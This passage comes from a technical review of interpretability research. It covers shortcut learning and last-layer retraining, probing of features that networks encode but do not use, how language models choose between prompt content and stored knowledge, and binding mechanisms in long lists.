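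These experiments all used small models or standard benchmarks. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to train very large models stably with SGD, so developers mostly choose between Adam and Muon. The closest evidence they cite on that choice is a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, in which the language model GPT-2 memorised more of its training data when trained with Muon than with Adam or SGD.

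## Features that are learned but given too little weight

A network can learn a good core feature and still act on a shortcut, because its final layer gives the shortcut more weight. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this accounts for many failures that earlier researchers had blamed on poor representations. The argument has two premises:

1. A simple classifier can recover the core feature from the activations that feed the final layer.
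2. Fitting a new final layer on a small balanced set, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, restores accuracy on the groups of inputs that the network got wrong.

If both are true, the network had already learned the right feature but gave it too little weight. Refitting one layer takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting, and later work often calls it last-layer retraining. It has five steps:

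1. Train the whole network in the usual way on the full, biased dataset.
2. Build a balanced set with equal numbers from each group. For Waterbirds, this means keeping every image in the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the other three.
3. Discard the final layer, run the balanced images through the rest of the network and record the activations that come out.
4. Fit a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the label from those activations. A penalty on the weights pushes those of unhelpful features to zero.
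5. Repeat with ten different balanced subsets, average the weights and use the result as the new final layer.

In the earlier example of the gull in the forest, the bird had a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 2. Balancing the data lowers the background's weight. With the bird's weight held at 1, logistic regression minimises its average error at a background weight of about 2.2 if bird and background match in 95% of the photographs, and at 0 if they match in half. The gull's score therefore rises from 1 − 2.2 = −1.2 to 1, although its features are the same.

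Kirichenko and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets and two text datasets. They compared it with group DRO, a method that trains the whole network while giving extra weight to whichever group currently has the highest error. Group DRO needs to know the group of every training example, whereas retraining needs this only for a small validation set. The table gives accuracy on the worst group:

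| Dataset and task | Shortcut | Standard training | After retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | Mention of an identity group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

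Retraining lowers accuracy on inputs like those in the training set, because the shortcut helps on them. Average accuracy over the training mix fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

Refitting the final layer corrected only part of the bias toward texture in a network trained on ImageNet. On images whose shape and texture pointed to different objects, the network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the final layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

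### Better weights or better features

Group DRO might work by teaching a network better features or by weighting the same features better. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested these explanations by retraining the last layer of networks trained in different ways. If group DRO had taught better features, its advantage should have survived retraining. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO before retraining, and 91.1% and 90% after. Across the six datasets, no robust training method beat standard training by more than one or two points after retraining. On most datasets, retraining did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their final layers were already close to optimal.

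Some researchers had reported gains from retraining even when the new examples were as unbalanced as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) traced most of those gains to hidden improvements in balance. For instance, one method gives extra weight to examples the network gets wrong, most of which come from the small groups. When Hill and colleagues controlled the balance directly, retraining helped substantially only if the new examples were better balanced than the training set.

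The balanced examples provide evidence the network lacks about which of its features is the core one. Hill and colleagues also compared retraining at a given balance with training the whole network at that balance, and found similar worst-group accuracy. This supports the weighting argument, because features learned from biased data worked nearly as well as those learned from balanced data.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on artificial inputs with a simple shortcut and a harder core rule. The hidden units split into two groups, one for each. Retraining worked mainly by reducing the final-layer weights on the shortcut group. The shortcut units remained after the network had learned the core rule, which fits the preliminary evidence from LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task. Stronger or simpler shortcuts also delayed learning of the core rule, so if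 training stops early, the network may have few core features to reweight.

A balanced set does not remove every bias. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, showed that a standard linear classifier favours directions along which the activations vary most, because large weights are penalised. If a shortcut varies five times as widely as the core feature, it needs only one-fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the output. The penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, so it is one twenty-fifth as large for the shortcut.

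Holstege and colleagues' remedy is whitening, which removes correlations between the activations and rescales them so that every direction has the same variance. It requires no knowledge of the shortcut. In simulations where the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and half the time in testing, whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy, provided there were fewer irrelevant inputs than training examples. They also found that it improved robustness on standard benchmarks and could help when added to last-layer retraining.

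### What pretraining contributes

Waterbirds is weaker evidence than it appears that networks learn the relevant feature despite a spurious correlation, because the networks tested largely started with a good bird feature. Izmailov and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet and fitted a new final layer without training the rest on Waterbirds. Its accuracy on the worst group was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% for a network that had also trained on the biased photographs. A larger network with broader pretraining scored 94% without that training and 94.3% with it. Many of the bird species in Waterbirds were classes in the pretraining data.

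In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) started from random weights instead, and retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 67.4% to 73.3%. Their network was also smaller, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. Training on the target data matters more on satellite photographs, chest X-rays and CelebA, where it improved how well the core feature could be decoded in every network that Izmailov and colleagues tested.

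### A shortcut that never fails

In most of these datasets, the shortcut is occasionally wrong, so learning the core feature can still reduce the training loss. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) used a shortcut that was always right for part of the task. Each image joined one of two handwritten digits to a photograph of a car, truck, cat or dog, and the label named the photograph. In training, the digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats, and the other digit only with trucks and dogs.

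In training, the digit already distinguished cars from trucks, so the network had to learn to tell a car from a cat but never a car from a truck. When Du tested every combination, the network classified 99% of dogs shown with a 1 as cats, and its overall accuracy was 49.24%. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy to 68.12%, which closed only about half the gap to the 87.75% reached by a network trained on the photographs alone.

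Almost all of the biased network's errors stayed within the right broad category. It separated vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time, close to the baseline's 98.30%. The network kept the distinctions that training required, but it either discarded or never learned well those that the digit made unnecessary.

Noise can limit the core feature even when the shortcut is imperfect. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a two-layer linear network that predicts a number from a core feature and a shortcut. Core noise is the part of the answer that the core feature cannot predict, and shortcut noise is the random variation in the shortcut. During training, the error is lowest when the core feature gets this share of the weight:

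share = shortcut noise / (core noise + shortcut noise)

Both noise values are variances. If the core noise is 1 and the shortcut noise is 9, the share is 9/10. If the values are swapped, it is 1/10.

Suppose the network has compressed the core signal and the shortcut into one internal feature, and the shortcut is only noise after the shift. If the core signal makes up 9/10 of the feature, the new final layer needs to scale the feature up only slightly to restore it. If the core signal makes up 1/10, the layer has to multiply the feature by 10, which also raises the weight on the shortcut from 0.9 to 9. Retraining then has to compromise between a weak core signal and more noise from the shortcut.

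Ye and colleagues proved that when the core noise is smaller than the shortcut noise, the error after retraining approaches at most (1 + core noise / shortcut noise) times the lowest possible error. In the favourable case above, this bound is 11% above the lowest possible error. When the core noise is larger than the shortcut noise, they proved that some excess error is unavoidable, and it can be large.

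Their experiments with digits joined to photographs matched the theory. When the labels were noisier than the shortcut, training on the biased data left the network with worse features than it started with. Waterbirds is not such a case, because the bird always determines the label and the background is wrong 5% of the time. A medical task could be one if doctors often disagree about the diagnosis but a hospital's marker is always visible in the scan.

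### Core and shortcut features that overlap

A final layer can reweight two features only if the activations distinguish them. Suppose one unit outputs c + s and another outputs c + 0.8s, where c is the core feature and s is the shortcut. Neither unit carries c alone, but a final layer can recover it, because 5 × (c + 0.8s) − 4 × (c + s) = c. This combination also amplifies noise, and the amplification grows as the two mixtures become more similar. Here, if each unit carries independent random noise with standard deviation 1, the noise in the combination has standard deviation √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4.

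Chew and Wang argue that global average pooling, a common component of image classifiers, causes this kind of mixing. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each unit, and pooling replaces each grid with its average. In their test images, which also paired a digit with a photograph, a single unit often responded to the digit at some positions and to the photograph at others, so averaging merged the two responses.

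Chew and Wang measured reliance on the core feature by swapping each half of the image and recording how much the output changed. If swapping the photograph, which is the core feature, changes the output by 3 and swapping the digit changes it by 1, the core share is 3/(3 + 1) = 75%. The core share was 95.6% for a network trained on unbiased data, 69.9% for a biased network, and 81.6% for the biased network after last-layer retraining. They then replaced the averaging with an attention module that learns which positions to use, and trained it together with the final layer on balanced data, which raised the share to 95.2%.

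Accuracy on images where the digit was misleading improved much less, from 67.5% to 75.6% with retraining and to 79.0% with both retraining and attention. By then the network relied on the photograph almost as much as an unbiased network does, so most of the remaining errors probably come from a weak core feature rather than the digit's influence.

These results partly conflict with those of Qiu and colleagues, who also reported separate core and shortcut units in image networks. The degree of mixing probably depends on the architecture and task, so researchers should measure it before relying on retraining.

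*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) proposes measuring mixing in language models by training one probe for the task and one for the shortcut, then taking the absolute cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. The result is 0 when the directions are perpendicular and 1 when they lie on the same line. In the two-unit example, the weights that recover c are (−4, 5) and those that recover s are (5, −5), which gives 0.99.

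Singh fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In one version, negative training reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training reviews fit this pattern, accuracy on normal text fell from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma. The cosine in the deeper layers was about 0.3. In another version, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Probes could decode the prefix almost perfectly, yet the cosine was lower and Gemma still scored 84.2% on reviews without the prefix.

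The measure doesn't rank every shortcut correctly. On Llama, the speaker prefix produced a 30-point gap between reviews with and without it, while a third shortcut, the number of words two sentences share, produced a 15-point gap. The two shortcuts had about the same cosine, roughly 0.1 to 0.15.

Singh also penalised alignment between the two directions during training. This raised accuracy without the shortcut by exactly 10.0 points for both models on capitalisation and shared words, but did not change it for the speaker prefix. Four identical gains are unusual enough that the result needs replicating. Singh did not retrain the last layer, so the link between a low cosine and successful reweighting is plausible but untested here.

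### What a probe finds and what a network can use

In last-layer retraining, the probe has the same form as the layer it replaces and becomes part of the network, so the network can use whatever the probe finds. The network may not be able to use what a probe finds in an earlier layer.

Large vision-language models give text answers to questions about images. They turn an image into a sequence of tokens and place these tokens before the question. Later layers must move the relevant detail from the image tokens to the position where the answer begins. The model can answer wrongly because the image tokens lack the detail or because it fails to use the detail they contain.

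Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often each happens. They asked two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. Their probe passes the activations of the object's image tokens through the model's own output layer, which ranks every word in its vocabulary. For a red traffic light, the probe counts how many other colour words rank below "red" at each layer, and a small classifier combines the results. Because the probe uses the model's own output layer, it is less likely to construct an answer the model could not reach.

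By this measure, LLaVA had encoded the necessary evidence in 84.4% of its errors, and Qwen in 70.0%. Because a probe can be wrong, the team also derived a lower bound on these shares. Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 20% of errors, and would find none in 80% of the cases where evidence is truly absent. Then evidence is absent in at most 0.2/0.8 = 25% of errors, and in at least 75% the model encoded the evidence but failed to use it.

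Nobody can observe directly which cases lack evidence, so the team made the object harder to see, for example by blurring it, and used how often the probe then found nothing to calculate the bound. Some evidence survives the blur, so this rate should be lower than if the evidence were absent, which makes the bound cautious. The bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, and they hold only if the probe behaves on altered images as the team assumes.

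Increasing the models' attention to the object corrected errors with detectable evidence at twice the rate of errors without such evidence, which gives some support to this explanation.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar result for three models on twelve benchmarks. Probes could read the evidence for the correct answer from the middle layers, but that evidence had little effect on the output until the last layers. Interchange interventions confirmed this, changing the answer only when they replaced late activations.

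*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which altering the image hardly changed a model's answer. In all six models tested, a probe on the image-processing part distinguished altered images from originals with 72 to 79% accuracy. This is weaker evidence of unused knowledge, because chance is 50% and detecting an alteration is easier than encoding the detail needed to answer the question.

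In these failures, as on Waterbirds, the information is present but the output does not depend on it enough. Refitting the final layer helps on Waterbirds, but it cannot help here if the detail never reaches the position where the model produces its answer.

### Whether a feature keeps its meaning

Reweighting also assumes that a feature responds to the same thing after the shift. *Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for checking this one unit at a time. It displays the images that activate a unit most strongly in the original data beside the images that activate it most strongly in the new data.

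In one test, each handwritten digit was given its own colour, and a small network was trained to name the digits. The colours were then shuffled among the digits. Some units had responded to a colour, such as the green of the zeros, and still did after the shuffle. Two of them reached 91% and 83.5% of their original peak activation, but now for different digits. These units still detected colours, but the relation between colour and digit had changed, which is a problem of weighting.

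A unit that responded to dark yellow reached 83.6% of its original peak when the colours were shuffled, but only 23.4% when Sarkar and colleagues replaced them with colours from outside the training set. A final layer that depended on this unit would receive a much weaker signal than in training.

Sarkar and colleagues scored these effects separately. Their novelty score measures the drop in a unit's strongest average response to any class. Their spuriousness score measures how much the ranking of classes by average response changes, and equals 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is the rank correlation between the old and new averages. Shuffled colours gave low novelty and high spuriousness, while new colours gave high novelty and moderate spuriousness.

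The spuriousness score misses some changes because it ignores the sign of ρ. If a unit's average responses to three classes change from 5, 3 and 1 to 1, 3 and 5, ρ is −1 and the score is 0, the same as if nothing had changed.

The tool also revealed changes that are harder to repair. In an ImageNet classifier, one unit responded mainly to honeycombs when the inputs were photographs. It was also the most active unit for a painting-style image of a bottle cap, which the network classified as a honeycomb. Changing the weight on that unit alone cannot separate bottle caps from honeycombs, so the network needs other units that still distinguish them. Similarly, sketches of brain coral activated units that had responded to wool.

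Accuracy can drop even when a network's features barely change. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of a standard set of small photographs, accuracy was 10% lower than on the original, but the units responded to nearly the same classes. Sarkar and colleagues found more mislabelled and difficult images in the new set.

This evidence is descriptive. The images that activate a unit most show little about how it responds to ordinary inputs, and the team did not ablate units to test whether they caused the errors. Still, Kirichenko and colleagues found results consistent with this evidence when they refitted the final layer of an ImageNet network on images with randomly swapped backgrounds. Accuracy rose substantially on objects against unfamiliar backgrounds, but only slightly on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions in which the objects themselves look different.

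## Choosing between the prompt and stored knowledge

When a language model is asked where Paris is and answers "France", it uses a fact stored in its weights. If the prompt begins with the statement that Paris is in England, the model has two candidate answers, England from the prompt and France from stored knowledge. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Neither source is always better. A document in the prompt may be newer than the model's training data, but it may also contain a false claim that an attacker planted.

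The model selects a source at run time, since changing the wording of the prompt can change which source determines the answer. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) argue in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* that a model that can follow either source must at least recall the stored answer, read the prompt's answer and decide which to output. If the prompt says that Paris is in England, an answer of "England" doesn't show that the model made this decision, because a model that never learned where Paris is could only give the prompt's answer.

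### Attention heads that favour one source

Early work looked for the choice between the prompt and stored knowledge in individual attention heads. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. They used each head's contribution to the residual stream to compute a score for each city. In Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, one head in layer 15 consistently gave the true capital the higher score. When they multiplied that head's signal by −0.7, the model gave the city from the prompt 88% of the time and the true capital 4% of the time. This shows that the head can control the answer, but because a negative multiplier reverses the head's signal instead of removing it, the result doesn't show how much the head contributes in an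 unedited run. Pushing the model toward the true capital was harder.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, described the conflict as a competition between recalling a fact and copying from the prompt. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and found that a few attention heads had a large effect on whether the model continued with "Apple" or "Google". *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) divided the influential heads into memory heads and context heads, and shifted models toward one source by disabling heads that promoted the other.

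Two replications in 2025 reproduced the main effect but raised doubts about what the heads do. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated Ortu and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2. When the researchers multiplied two heads' attention to the false word by 5, the number of true answers rose from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000. They then replaced the false statements in the prompts with true ones. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have made no difference, but GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90% with a multiplier of 5 and below 70% with a multiplier of 10. The heads apparently suppress copying whether the statement is true or false.

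Campregher and colleagues also found that 62% of the GPT-2 prompts contained the true answer inside the name of the thing asked about. With a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of those prompts and on 23% of the others. Much of its apparent recall was therefore probably copying from another part of the prompt. The heads' roles also varied by topic. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, one head favoured the prompt's answer when the answer was a location and the stored answer when it was a language.

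Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that GPT-2 small had stored the true answer for only 5,179 of the dataset's 10,000 prompts, although the dataset was supposed to contain only facts that the model had stored. The original findings held after they corrected this, but the heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) argues that one component can carry both stored information and information from the prompt, which would explain why a fixed list of memory heads and context heads does not transfer well.

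### One direction for the decision

Minder and colleagues looked for what determines the choice between the prompt and stored knowledge, instead of the heads that promote each answer. They needed a model that could follow either source on command, so they wrote prompts containing a claim, a question and an instruction either to ignore the claim or to rely only on it. Their measure, pair accuracy, gives credit for a claim and question only if the model answers correctly under both instructions. A model that always relies on the claim is right half the time but has a pair accuracy of 0%.

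They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples of this task. They then ran it on two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and replaced the output of the attention heads at the last token in one run with the output from the other. Doing this in layers 12 to 16 was enough to change the answer in either direction.

To test whether those layers supplied the answer or only recorded which source to use, the team decoded the model's internal state after every layer to see which answer was most probable at that point. The prompt's answer had a low probability until after layer 24, long after the swapped layers. This suggests that layers 12 to 16 record the instruction and that later layers retrieve the matching answer. The team also made swaps between prompts with the same instruction but different answers. The stored answer and the prompt's answer entered at different layers, and neither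 swap worked without layer 24. Minder and colleagues suggest that layer 24 loads one answer or the other depending on the signal from the earlier layers.

They then asked whether that signal lies along a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16. They trained a unit vector u so that swapping only the coordinate along u between two runs would flip the answer. This is an interchange intervention in which the researchers learn the direction by optimisation. They next replaced the donor's coordinate with a constant:

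h' = h + (c − z)u

Here z is the run's original coordinate along u, and c is the value the edit sets it to, either 6 to follow the prompt or −6 to follow stored knowledge. If z = −2 and c = 6, the edit adds 8u. Pair accuracy was 83% when this edit replaced the written instruction, compared with 95% for the same model with written instructions.

The same vector also worked in models that had not been trained on the task. In the original instruct model, setting the coordinate gave a pair accuracy of 73%, far better than written instructions did. In the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, it worked very well when the prompt contained ten solved examples, but pair accuracy was 0% without them. The team found vectors with similar effects in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. Across versions of Llama, models tended to perform the task better when the two instructions produced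 more widely separated coordinates (a correlation of 0.908).

Minder and colleagues argue from these results that the direction is fundamental, meaning that it exists before any training on the task and that fine-tuning or worked examples only teach the model to set its value. The transfer to the original instruct model is good evidence that the direction exists before training. But the team chose u for its ability to flip answers and c for its performance on a validation set, so the 83% result shows only that the coordinate can control the choice. The evidence that unedited models use the coordinate is the correlation, which is based on a small number of model versions.

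The control also works better when the prompt contains the exact answer to copy. In arithmetic tests, a prompt might state that (5 + 1)/2 = 7, or state only that 5 + 1 = 8 and leave the model to work out (5 + 1)/2 from that. Models were generally better at giving the answer that followed from the prompt in the first case. The direction may therefore control copying more than reasoning with information from the prompt.

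### The authority of a claim

Ordinary prompts seldom include an instruction to ignore a document. More often, the wording of a claim suggests how far to trust it. As described earlier, Shih and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B accepts that the grass is purple far more often when the prompt presents this as definite than as an unverified rumour. They tested whether the model uses an internal representation of how authoritative the wording is when it chooses between the prompt and its stored knowledge.

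The authority direction at each layer is the average activation for high-authority wording minus the average for low-authority wording. Both averages come from prompts in which the claim was true, so the prompt and stored knowledge gave the same answer. The direction therefore could not simply encode which source the model was about to follow.

On prompts with false claims, steering the activations for rumours by adding a multiple of the direction raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 14% to 76%. Subtracting it from the activations for definite claims lowered that share from 90% to 6%. Directions estimated from other cues, such as a credible source, cited evidence or a consensus, also worked on prompts containing each other's cues. The exception was first-person confidence. Replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed the model's choices by only about 1 percentage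 point, and the direction estimated from that contrast had little effect.

Since steering can succeed along a direction that the model hardly uses, Shih and colleagues also ran interchange interventions. They took pairs of prompts that made the same false claim with high and low authority, and swapped the coordinates along the authority direction at eight layers. They measured the result as gap closure:

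gap closure = (rise in low-authority prompts + fall in high-authority prompts) / original gap

Both the rise and the fall are changes in the share of answers that follow the prompt. For example, a model might follow 90% of definite claims and 14% of rumours, a gap of 76 points. If the swap raises the share for rumours to 40% and lowers it for definite claims to 64%, gap closure is (26 + 26)/76 = 68%.

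Gap closure was 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, and almost zero for swaps along random directions. The formula adds the effects of the two swaps, so gap closure would be 200% if the swaps completely reversed the model's behaviour. On average, each swap therefore reproduced about a third of the effect of the wording in Qwen and about 15% in OLMo.

The comparison with random directions is also lenient. Shih and colleagues built stricter controls from directions along which the activations naturally vary. The authority direction had about seven times the effect of the best of these controls in Qwen, but only 1.2 times in Llama, and the difference in OLMo was marginal. The evidence that the authority direction matters more than other directions with large natural variation is therefore strong only for Qwen.

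Swapping two directions in Qwen instead of one roughly doubled the effect on held-out colour facts. But pairs built from shuffled authority labels did at least as well in all 99 trials. The second direction affects which source the model uses but is not specific to authority.

### Directions and values across tasks

Shih and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions about what objects are made of. On these materials questions, a direction estimated from the same kind of question closed 57% of the gap, compared with 9% for one estimated from colour questions and 4% for the best control direction. On colour questions, the colour direction closed 74% of the gap and the materials direction closed 21%. The model therefore seems to encode authority along somewhat different directions for different kinds of question. The test may exaggerate the difference, because the team estimated and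 tested the colour directions on the same facts but used new objects for the materials test.

The values along those directions transferred much better. The team inserted the coordinates from colour prompts along the materials direction, which closed 76% of the gap, or 68% when they first rescaled the coordinates to match the materials prompts. When the team mixed up which values came from high-authority prompts, the insertion closed only 8%. Average values for high and low authority worked about as well as values from individual prompts. The two tasks therefore appear to share a scale for authority, even though the model writes the value along a different direction in each.

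In a third experiment, on facts about states and countries, Shih and colleagues estimated a direction on one set and tested it on the other. Decoding was almost perfect, with the direction correctly ranking a random pair of high- and low-authority prompts at least 99.5% of the time. To test for a causal effect, the team swapped coordinates at one layer at a time. This changed the model's choices by at most 0.014 on countries and 0.038 on states, while the prompts' wording changed them by 0.454 and 0.492.

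They also added redundant sentences to the prompts, such as statements that each place is itself. This cut the effect of authority wording to 0.120 on countries and 0.065 on states, but the direction still decoded authority almost perfectly. A model can evidently represent a claim as authoritative even when authority has little influence on its answer.

The tiny effects of the swaps are weaker evidence that the model ignores the direction, because the swaps used a direction from the other set of facts, an approach that had also worked poorly between colours and materials. They also changed one layer at a time, whereas the successful swaps on colours changed eight. Shih and colleagues leave open how repeated swaps would affect the results for states and countries.

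### Whether the two results conflict

Minder and colleagues report one direction that works across datasets and versions of a model, while Shih and colleagues report directions that lose most of their effect on a different task. Minder and colleagues varied an explicit instruction about which source to use, whereas Shih and colleagues varied the authority of a claim, which is only one reason to believe it.

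Instructions have a much larger and more uniform effect on behaviour. Jeripity Venkata (2026, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*) gave five commercial and open models a false sentence and one of two instructions. When told to rely only on the document, all five always did. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

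Minder and colleagues may have found a signal close to the decision, with the authority of a claim being one of several inputs that the model computes differently for different kinds of question. This would reconcile the results, and it predicts that swapping authority values should also change the coordinate that Minder and colleagues found. None of the papers discussed here tests this prediction.

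Minder and colleagues set the coordinate to a constant chosen because it worked. Shih and colleagues inserted only values that occurred in real runs, which is a stricter test of what the unedited model uses.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, provide more evidence for a general control. They computed the average activation at the last token for a question alone, subtracted the average for the same question after a passage with a false answer, and added multiples of the difference at one layer. Positive multiples favour stored knowledge and negative ones favour the prompt. They estimated the direction on one dataset and tested it on four others. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shares of answers were:

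| Test dataset | Stored answer, before and after steering toward it | Prompt's answer, before and after steering toward it |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.8% → 83.9% | 81.4% → 90.8% |
| MacNoise | 46.2% → 60.0% | 27.0% → 34.1% |
| MemoTrap | 66.7% → 75.4% | 30.0% → 53.3% |
| CounterFact | 35.7% → 38.9% | 60.0% → 60.7% |

The direction transferred well to ParaConflict but hardly at all to CounterFact. Some of its effect comes from the presence of a passage, whether or not it conflicts with stored knowledge. A direction computed from passages that agreed with stored knowledge raised the share of stored answers on ParaConflict to 72.6%, compared with 86.5% for one computed from conflicting passages. Steering also lowered accuracy on questions without a conflicting passage, from 100% to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset and which way the model was steered.

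Lou and colleagues also report gains on tasks that require a model to use retrieved documents, long conversations or written rules. Llama's score rose from 62% to 82% on a test that required it to follow deliberately false documents, and by 0.4 to 4.7 points on six other tests. They attribute the gains to a greater preference for information in the prompt. In their appendix, however, they say that the corrected answers came from positive multiples, which elsewhere in the paper favour stored knowledge. Either the sign convention changed between experiments or the gains have another cause.

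Lou and colleagues describe their direction as a useful control axis, not a complete mechanism. That description also fits the evidence from Minder and colleagues and is compatible with what Shih and colleagues found. A direct test would take one fixed direction, swap the natural values along it between prompts that differ only in authority, and repeat this on several tasks.

### Well-known facts resist the prompt

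The choice of source also depends on the fact. Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and city appeared in the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models. The more often a country appeared, the more often the models gave its true capital when the prompt stated a false one. Models were also less likely to repeat the false capital if that city was common in the training text, so they repeated Beijing less often than Palikir. Larger models favoured stored answers more, and this shift appeared first for the most common countries.

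Jeripity Venkata tested whether fame has the same effect in newer models, using 450 questions such as who directed a particular film. The number of times people viewed the relevant Wikipedia page each month served as the measure of fame. In one condition, the model saw a false sentence and then the question. In the other, it first answered the question from memory and then saw the false sentence from a new source that disagreed. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence, for the least and most viewed thirds of the questions:

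| Model | Sentence alone, obscure facts | Sentence alone, famous facts | After answering first, obscure facts | After answering first, famous facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

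Fame made little difference in most models until they had committed to an answer. Telling a model in a single message that it had previously given that answer had a weaker effect. GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time, and fame made no visible difference.

In a regression for Llama, each unit increase in the natural logarithm of page views multiplied the odds of following the false sentence by e^(−0.445), or 0.64. Ten times as many views is an increase of 2.3 units, which multiplies the odds by about 0.36. For example, if Llama follows the false sentence for 85% of facts at one level of fame (odds of 5.7), it would follow it for about 67% of facts with ten times the views (odds of 2.0).

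Some of this effect may arise because the models never learned some of the facts. Without any document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, and a wrong guess about an obscure film may be easier to give up than a well-learned fact. When Jeripity Venkata told Llama its earlier answer in a single message, Llama followed the false sentence 83% of the time if that answer was wrong and 57% if it was right. For the commercial models, the difference was at most about two percentage points.

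Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models. Fame predicted reliance on stored knowledge in 17 of them, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3 models were trained on far more text than the Pythia models, and may store even obscure capitals firmly enough that fame no longer matters. Another possible explanation is that the team measured fame by how common a name is in general text, which may not match the Qwen3 models' unpublished training data.

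Fouilhé and colleagues found that the wording of the question could matter more than the fact it asked about. For Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of stored answers by 95 percentage points. Putting about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the claim from 29% to 93%. In the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, the same text often lowered that rate, by up to 28 and 39 points. A conclusion that a model generally follows the prompt or its stored knowledge is therefore reliable only for the form of prompt that the researchers tested.

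### Competing routes to an item in a long list

A model can also have several ways of reaching an answer when all the information is in the prompt. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", it has to work out that Ann and pie belong together. Earlier studies, mostly of very short lists, concluded that models do this by position, using "pie" to locate the second pair and then reading the name from it. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that position becomes unreliable in the middle of the list.

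Researchers have identified two other routes. The lexical route finds the group that contains the word in the question and returns the item bound to it. The reflexive route follows a pointer directly to the answer's own token. This is useful because a transformer reads from left to right. If "Ann" comes before "pie" in the prompt, the activations for "Ann" cannot include "pie", but the activations for "pie" can include a pointer back to "Ann".

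To separate the routes, the team designed pairs of prompts in which each route would give a different answer after an interchange intervention. For example:

| Group | Original prompt | Donor prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

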